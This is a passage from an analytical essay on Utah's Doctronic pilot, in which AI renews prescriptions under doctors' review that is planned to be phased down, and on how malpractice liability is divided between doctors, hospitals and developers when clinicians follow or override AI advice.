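Green would require an agency to prove that human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Utah is instead gathering evidence while an AI service, Doctronic, is in use. Residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through it since January 2026. A doctor still approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the results are good enough, Utah plans to have doctors check renewals only after Doctronic has issued them, and eventually check only a sample.

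Unlike a refill, a renewal generally needs authorisation from a licensed prescriber, and patients in areas with few doctors may struggle to get an appointment for it (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

### What the state agreed not to enforce

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is a signed contract despite its title. The office runs a "regulatory sandbox", which lets companies test products under relaxed rules. It signed the contract with Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing in October 2025. The contract runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

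The division promised not to enforce three groups of rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the contract:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, when the software authorises a renewal
- some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
- rules on professional conduct, for a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no contact with the patient.

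The promise about named prescribers matters most once doctors stop approving renewals in advance. A prescription could then carry the name of a doctor who never considered it and whose authority over it was only formal.

The office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Privacy law still applies in full, and patients keep their right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the office proposed striking the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the limit for renewals.

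### How the software handles a request

The contract lists about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and vitamins. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

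1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a database of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue tests.
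5. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Passing a renewal to a doctor is a form of deferral, but the rules for it come from guidelines and safety limits rather than from a comparison of the doctor's and the software's accuracy. The software should send a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if information conflicts, or if there are signs of a complication. Medical Economics (2026) also lists possible drug interactions. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists must be told that a renewal came from an AI system.

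### From approving every renewal to checking a sample

| Phase in the contract | What doctors review | Who has final decision authority over routine renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The doctor |
| 2: next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | The software |
| 3: all later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The software |

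The contract sets a single patient count across all drugs, but later accounts describe a separate count for each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* refers to the first 250 renewals in each class. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) likewise describes 250 requests in each class, followed by 1,000 that doctors review afterwards. The contract lists drugs from at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 advance reviews instead of 250. Counting by class would also be safer, because a good record with vitamins is little evidence of how the software will handle blood thinners.

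In July 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. On 4 November 2026, Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. The contract's original 12 months had ended by then, so the state has presumably extended it.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state's reply to critics, promises that Doctronic must show consistent safety before doctors' review moves to after the prescription, so the number of reviews does not settle when doctors step back. That move is decisive because, although doctors would check just as many renewals, the patient might already have the pills. A review the next morning would limit the harm from most mistakes, but one a month later might be too late. The state expects reviews "soon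 after" a prescription is issued, but the contract sets no deadline.

### Several agreement rates and what they measure

When the pilot was announced, the company said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). According to the contract, that figure comes from a study in which company scientists studied 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of the visits, and the leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study did not measure whether the software could tell when a long-term prescription was no longer suitable.

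In May 2026, Utah published results on actual renewals from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the figures, which are based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians.

| Result | What it measures | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | The software recommended renewal | All cases |
| 91% | The first doctor agreed | Cases where the software recommended renewal |
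| 97% | The first or a second doctor agreed | Cases where the software recommended renewal |
| 69% | The doctor agreed that the software was right not to renew | Cases the software passed to a doctor |

Out of 100 typical cases, the software would recommend renewal in 72 and refer the other 28 to doctors. The first doctor would approve about 66 of the 72 renewals, a second doctor would approve another 4, and neither would approve the remaining 2. Doctors would consider about 19 of the 28 referrals justified and 9 overly cautious, so the first doctor would agree with the software in about 85 of the 100 cases. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* lists medical complications and the need for new laboratory work as reasons for referral.

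The 97% agreement rate favors the software because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved. This second review could raise the rate but not lower it. When the first doctors withheld approval, they asked for more information, which most of the second doctors thought unnecessary. The doctors therefore disagreed about how much one needs to know before renewing a drug, which is also the main question in the public dispute.

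Records published in October complicate the 72% figure. Nonalgorithmic summarises the data, which the company reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If it had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations. Both figures could be right if many patients gave up or failed an identity check before the software reached a decision, but then the 72% covers only the patients who got that far.

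In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI because of safety concerns. The number of renewals reviewed is unclear. If the 13 came from the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was at least 2.2%, close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the May figures. Out of all 2,317 requests, it would be only 0.6%. A doctor had to approve each renewal, so these 13 presumably never reached a pharmacy, but all of them could have if doctors had reviewed renewals only after they were sent.

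The company has publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

### What 250 cases can rule out

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If such errors occur independently in a share *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰.

If software made serious errors in about 1.2% of renewals, it would still have a 5% chance of handling 250 cases without one. A record of 250 cases with no serious errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1.2%. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make about 1,200 serious errors.

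| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row shows why problems with individual drugs are hard to detect. If 250 renewals were spread evenly over a class of 21 drugs, doctors would see only about 12 for each, far too few to notice that the software handles one of them badly.

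The calculation also assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, an error rate of up to 2.4% is still plausible after 250 renewals in which they found none. Doctors who see the software's recommendation first may well miss some errors through automation bias. The state could test them as a bank could test its loan officers, by adding invented requests with known dangers.

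Doctors who checked only a sample of renewals would find rare problems slowly. If the service issued 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error a month, doctors who checked 5% to 10% of renewals would find one, on average, every 10 to 20 months. Complaints and hospital visits might reveal the problem sooner, but patients don't always connect an illness with a drug they have taken for years.

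None of this shows that the software is more dangerous than a doctor. Doctors also renew drugs they should have stopped, and a fair comparison would need their error rate on similar requests. The pilot's agreement rates don't measure doctors' errors, because they are calculated with the doctor's answer as the correct one.

A good safety record for one version of the software also would not automatically carry over to a version that approves more renewals. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, since doctors had judged many escalations too cautious. That would spare some patients a delay, but the state should probably restart at least part of the count after such a change.

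### The medical board's request to stop

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

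The state refused the next day, saying that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety targets. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

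The state's answer is convincing as long as doctors approve renewals in advance, but it doesn't justify the later phases, which worried the critics more. The American College of Physicians wrote in June that agreement between the software and its reviewers does not by itself show that the software is safe to use independently.

Critics also dispute who should supervise the test. Perrone reports that the five-member board overseeing the programme consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state replied to the licensing board that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. The office has since formed a joint working group with the licensing board. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He told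 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service started. The company could have collected such data without putting patients at risk by running the software on old renewal requests, as researchers did with mammograms.

### Renewing a drug without seeing the blood tests

A doctor who renews a blood-pressure drug may want to know whether the patient's kidneys are still working properly. Doctronic can ask the patient whether she has had her tests, but public documents do not show that it can see the results. Jaiswal and colleagues made this criticism in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026, writing that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" (quoted in Nonalgorithmic).

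The same gap makes the agreement rates weaker evidence. In the state's May figures, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If neither the AI nor the doctor knows that a patient's kidney function has halved, both will approve the renewal and the case will count as agreement.

The office largely conceded the point in its May memorandum. It described the pharmacy data as "a fill record" and a full medical record as "a clinical narrative", and noted that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it argued that ordinary care often falls short too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30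 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office admitted the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them.

The office considered three remedies. Requiring access to the full record would be safest but would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Changing nothing would leave the gap. It recommended a compromise, in which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and must record the reason if they decline.

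To justify the compromise, the office argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. It names metformin as a drug for which a kidney test is relevant, and metformin is on the list. So is levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests. The office also proposed new conditions for several listed drugs:

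- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days, and have current laboratory results on file.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first renewal.

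These are sensible precautions, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Doctronic's list no longer includes several medicines, among them a drug for irregular heartbeats. But they imply that some drugs on the original list did need laboratory monitoring. Requiring recent laboratory results for every such drug would answer the critics better than a general encouragement to share records, and it would not affect patients who only want to renew an allergy tablet.

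### Access and cost

Doctronic's chief executives argue that patients going without medicine is the greater danger. In a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*, they cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. The office cites the same estimate and puts the avoidable cost at $100 billion to $300 billion a year. In its proposal to the state, the company noted that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas.

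For a patient who would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets, the alternative to Doctronic is no treatment, so a service that makes some mistakes could still leave her better off. But renewals can prevent far fewer deaths than the national toll. Matt Pavelle, the other chief executive, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in obtaining a prescription, a figure that includes patients who cannot afford the drug. Other patients forget their tablets or stop because of side effects, and a faster renewal will not help most of them.

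There is also little evidence yet about the benefits. The office's status note mentions anecdotal reports of round-the-clock access and help in several languages, but most measurements will come in later phases. The state could start measuring now by asking users what they would have done without the service. If most would have obtained the renewal from their own doctor a few days later, the gain is mainly convenience, and the state should tolerate less risk.

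Cost creates pressure to remove the doctor. At $150 an hour, the $4 price of a renewal pays for about a minute and a half of a doctor's time, with nothing left for the identity check or the software. That price is therefore unlikely to cover careful review of every renewal. A cheaper arrangement might keep advance review for riskier drugs and let the software renew the safest ones on its own.

### More pilots before the first has finished

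Utah expanded its programme in October 2026, while doctors were still approving all of Doctronic's renewals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

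The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because it covers first-time prescriptions, though doctors must still review every case, as KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports. For a renewal, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, whereas for a first prescription the software also has to get the diagnosis right. But acne is rarely dangerous, so an error may do less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

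### Utah's definition of meaningful review

On 24 November 2026, the office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, which it had prepared with state representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. The right-hand column below matches these classes to Doctronic's phases, based on an interpretation of the draft.

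| Class | What the software does | Closest phase of the Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Doctors approve every renewal |
| Directive | Acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol | Doctors review every renewal afterwards |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Doctors review a sample |

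The draft would allow directive and integrated autonomous systems to operate only under a sandbox agreement. It also contains liability rules and would require hospitals to record who may act on each tool's output and when a clinician must review or overrule it.

Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider assesses the software's output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count as meaningful review.

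| Practice that does not count | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of outputs | A doctor reads one renewal in ten |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor reads yesterday's renewals |
| Confirming only that the system ran or a form is complete | A doctor checks that the patient answered every question |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | A renewal goes out at 5 p.m. if nobody objects |
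| Giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor signs 200 renewals in an hour |

Utah's draft definition is stricter than the American insurance laws in the most important respect, because it includes time and workload. An insurer in Nebraska could probably defend a two-minute review by pointing to a second document the physician had read. Under Utah's wording, the question would be whether two minutes was enough to judge the case. But the draft sets no minimum review time, so regulators and courts would have to decide how many renewals an hour are too many.

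Doctronic may already have trouble meeting the rule on information. If a doctor needs a recent kidney test to decide whether to renew a drug, and neither she nor the software can see one, her approval may not count as meaningful review. The pilot would then need its sandbox agreement even while a doctor signs every renewal.

The definition covers how doctors review, but not whether their reviews improve the results. A doctor with enough time who approves everything would satisfy it. The state would still need to measure how often doctors catch dangerous renewals and how often they delay safe ones.

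### A licence for the software

A rival proposal would make it much easier for software to work alone. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the version from September 2026, under which a state would license a company as a new type of health care provider. The company's AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person supervising each case. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. ALEC, a conservative legislative group, has posted a related draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, which would create the same type of provider.

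A new applicant would receive a two-year provisional licence, and a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted AI providers would need approval from two thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

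The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) defends the two-thirds rule as a protection against "professional turf wars", and compares AI with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who gained wider powers through supervised practice. The concern is reasonable, because doctors have a financial interest in keeping work for themselves. But the rule also makes it harder to pass restrictions that the safety data support. For example, a six-to-four vote to stop software from renewing a dangerous drug would fail.

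The American Medical Association also uses the word "licensure" in its October 2026 framework for clinical AI, but means permission for a system to perform a defined function, not a licence to practise medicine. This narrower meaning is closer to Utah's approach, which allows Doctronic only to renew prescriptions for listed drugs. It also fits the evidence better, because good results with renewals don't show that a system can diagnose.

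Supporters of the model bill can reply that a provisional licence is itself a trial. But unlike the first phase of the Doctronic pilot, it would not require a doctor to approve each case, and 90 days is a short time to judge an application. About three months after Doctronic's launch, Utah's office had received two monthly reports and said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions.

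## Malpractice blame when doctor and software disagree

A doctor who expects blame for overruling software is less free to overrule it, even where the law reserves the decision for her. In practice, some of her authority passes to the software.

To win a malpractice case in the United States or Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American juries usually judge whether the care was reasonable, after hearing experts from both sides. German courts rely heavily on independent experts they appoint. Courts have decided very few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones.

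### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the first of two such experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Of them, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions, which differed only in the information about AI. The exact percentages below come from Nonalgorithmic and the rounded ones from Brown University.

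| Version of the case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | About half |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI flagged the bleed, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The AI's flag added 16.6 percentage points to the share who sided with the patient. If the five groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist unless participants also learned the AI's error rate. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the experiment's other case, where a radiologist missed a lung cancer and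 the patient died, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and forgive the radiologist once they learn that AI makes mistakes. But a false-alarm share of one half is a weak excuse in this case, because the other half of the flags are real bleeds and a radiologist should look very carefully before dismissing one. London's breast-screening arbiters had a much better excuse, because only about one in 26 of the women whose AI flags they overruled had cancer.

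A simple calculation shows how such verdicts could influence a doctor. Suppose that she has examined a flagged scan and thinks the flag is false. Let *p* be the chance that the patient is ill after all, *q* the chance that a jury would find her liable for the miss, *D* the damage to her of losing the case, and *c* the trouble to her of ordering another test. If every missed illness leads to a lawsuit and she considers only her own interests, she dismisses the flag when

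*p* < *c* ÷ (*q·D*).

If the doctor dismisses flags with up to a 6% chance of illness when *q* is 48.8%, she dismisses only those with up to a 4% chance when *q* is 72.9%. She now orders the extra test for patients whose chance of illness is between 4% and 6%. About one in 20 of these patients is ill, and the other 19 did not need the test. Bernstein calls this a risk of "defensive medicine".

The extra tests may still be worthwhile if a missed illness is very dangerous. Pressure to follow the software could also have helped in Nairobi, where clinical officers rejected many sound warnings. But fear of a lawsuit pushes doctors towards the software whether its disputed warnings are mostly right, as in Nairobi, or mostly wrong, as in London.

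### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the same missed bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how the researchers randomly gave 282 participants one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. She found no bleed in either version, but nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

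The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so the extra reading reduced the radiologist's blame without helping the patient. It might help other patients, because a doctor who forms her own view first is less exposed to automation bias. But she might become more attached to that view, since people tend to keep their first answer even when advice to change it is right.

Reading every scan twice also takes time that radiologists may not have. And it conflicts with using AI to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, because a radiologist who knows why a scan is at the front already knows the AI's result.

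### Unusual treatments

Legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would deter doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors.

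Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI and then gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The dose harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by dose.

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
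|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with them, whichever dose they gave, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose. This explains why they rated doctors about equally for accepting and rejecting an unusual recommendation. Doctors who rejected it gained points for giving the standard dose but lost about as many for disagreeing with the AI.

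Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI for personalised treatment. This helps when the AI's advice is unusual but useful. But it also means that a doctor who distrusts the advice and follows standard practice may be less protected than if the AI had agreed with her. German doctors rated the nonstandard dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had recommended against it, although the sample was small and came from four academic hospitals.

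### What mock verdicts leave out

Participants in these experiments each read a short account alone, whereas real jurors hear experts argue and then decide together. The exact percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts, but the differences between versions are more trustworthy because the rest of the case was the same. Penn State notes that most malpractice claims end in settlements. Lawyers negotiate those partly by guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can matter even in cases that never go to trial.

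There are few real cases to check the experiments against. In Medical Economics (2025), Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI. The company's chief executive had seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Lawsuits tend to follow new technology after a delay. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites records from Cook County, Illinois, where the first suit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first involving CT after eight years and the first involving MRI after four.

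Hindsight is a problem in real trials as well as hypothetical ones. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. An AI's mark on the original scan shows jurors the abnormality and proves that the radiologist was warned at the time. The jury will not see the flags she dismissed correctly, because those patients had no reason to sue.

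The experiments also had participants judge an invented doctor, so they don't measure how often fear of a lawsuit changes a real doctor's diagnosis.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light misled operators into thinking a valve had closed.

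Public attitudes to medical AI partly follow this pattern. Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins who wrote in 2025 that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", because people assume the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

But a doctor who takes the blame may have had plenty of control, in which case she is not a crumple zone. The radiologist in Bernstein's cases had a warning, could examine the scan and could order another test. If she looked carelessly, it is fair to hold her responsible. The term fits much better when a doctor approves a recommendation based on a laboratory result she could not see, or signs 200 renewals in an hour because her employer expects it.

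*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful-death case because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. By that reasoning, a contract can shift the blame to the doctor before anyone has asked whether she could have caught the error.

### Utah's draft rules

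Utah's draft law of November 2026 would divide liability according to whether the software acts before or after a clinician's review. Using AI, or not using it, would not by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acts on a wrong output, the law would presume she met the standard unless the system showed something that could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could overturn that presumption by proving a reasonable provider would have caught the error. According to Nonalgorithmic, the presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, including from liability for how they select, configure, deploy or monitor the system.

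This would largely stop doctors who follow bad advice from taking the blame for the software's error. It gives no similar protection to a doctor who rejects good advice, whom Bernstein's participants judged most harshly. The doctor could argue that declining to use AI is not a breach in itself, but a jury could still decide that a careful doctor would have heeded the flag. If the draft passes as written, following the software may become safer for doctors, while overriding it stays as risky as it is now.

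The words "reasonably have revealed" also leave much to the jury. Suppose a doctor approves a renewal without a recent kidney test because the software doesn't display one. Her lawyer would argue that nothing on the screen revealed the problem. The patient's lawyer would answer that the missing test should have alerted her. If the first argument usually won, doctors would have a reason to prefer software that shows them less, though developers would have less reason to supply it because they would remain liable for its faults.

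For systems that act before a clinician reviews the case, the draft goes further and treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom the patient can sue for malpractice. Nonalgorithmic reports that this covers the developer and anyone with the right or the practical means to put the system into use, set it up, limit it or switch it off. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. If a patient won $1 million and the developer had gone bankrupt, a hospital that also controlled the system could owe the whole sum.

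This rule matches liability to real authority better than the Alabama licence did. It would also prevent a sandbox contract such as Doctronic's from waiving malpractice liability. But its definition of control may be too broad. Read literally, it could cover a clinic doctor who can switch the system off but played no part in choosing it or setting it up. She could then owe the full damages for a decision she never saw, which would put her back in the crumple zone. Limiting the rule to people with real influence over how the system works would avoid this.

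### California keeps the judgment but not the protection

California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent professional judgment when AI informs care. According to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers AI that helps with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. AI may not independently perform functions legally reserved for licensed professionals.

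On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) describes two of the bill's provisions. One would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision-support software. The other would have limited defendants' ability to avoid liability by arguing that the clinician failed to override the AI.

Newsom objected that the first provision would make the state's Labor Commissioner settle questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. The concern is fair, since someone would have to decide whether a given override was medically sensible. His veto message did not discuss the second provision, although that was the one aimed most directly at the moral crumple zone. Because of the veto, a developer or hospital can still try to blame the doctor for not catching its software's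 mistake.

AB 1979 may help, because a hospital that punished every override would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment. Subtler pressure, such as ranking doctors by how many warnings they leave unresolved, would be harder to challenge. Penda Health used such rankings in Nairobi, apparently with good results, so a ban on all pressure to follow software could also do harm.

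Another new California law, SB 503, could help doctors defend themselves in court. Although mainly about bias, it requires developers to give hospitals and clinics documents on how they evaluated a system's performance and limitations. If these include error rates, a doctor's lawyer could show them to a jury. Error rates made a large difference to Bernstein's participants. Federal policy is moving the other way. Nonalgorithmic notes that from 28 December 2026, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how developers built a predictive tool or how well it performs.

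### Doctors, hospitals and developers

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants lawmakers to move much of the liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they require doctors to use a product that causes harm, and make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses. These clauses can make a vendor's customers pay for claims against the vendor.

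The AMA's underlying principle is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. The principle is good and often makes the developer liable, because the developer can correct a fault once for every patient, while each doctor has to catch it again. But the developer cannot examine the patient. When a chart on the doctor's desk contradicts the software's recommendation, the doctor is best placed to prevent harm, and protecting everyone who used the product "as intended" from liability could weaken her reason to read the chart.

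The AMA also insists on "meaningful physician oversight" of AI. Doctors who keep real authority over decisions should expect to bear some of the liability. A fairer liability shield would depend on whether the doctor had the time, information and power to catch the error.

Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and answer for them. He said that in most states, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform, because outsiders can find it hard to spot the systems' flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring duties that ignore how risky a product is.

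A developer may not see what happens to patients after its software makes a recommendation, and a hospital may not know that an update has changed how the software behaves. A contract could require the hospital to report errors and the developer to announce updates, and assign the cost of an injury to whichever failed to do so.

Anderson sees a sign of change in Doctronic, which has obtained malpractice insurance for its work in Utah. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient will be paid. It could also give the company a financial reason to make fewer errors, if the insurer charges more when doctors or auditors find errors.
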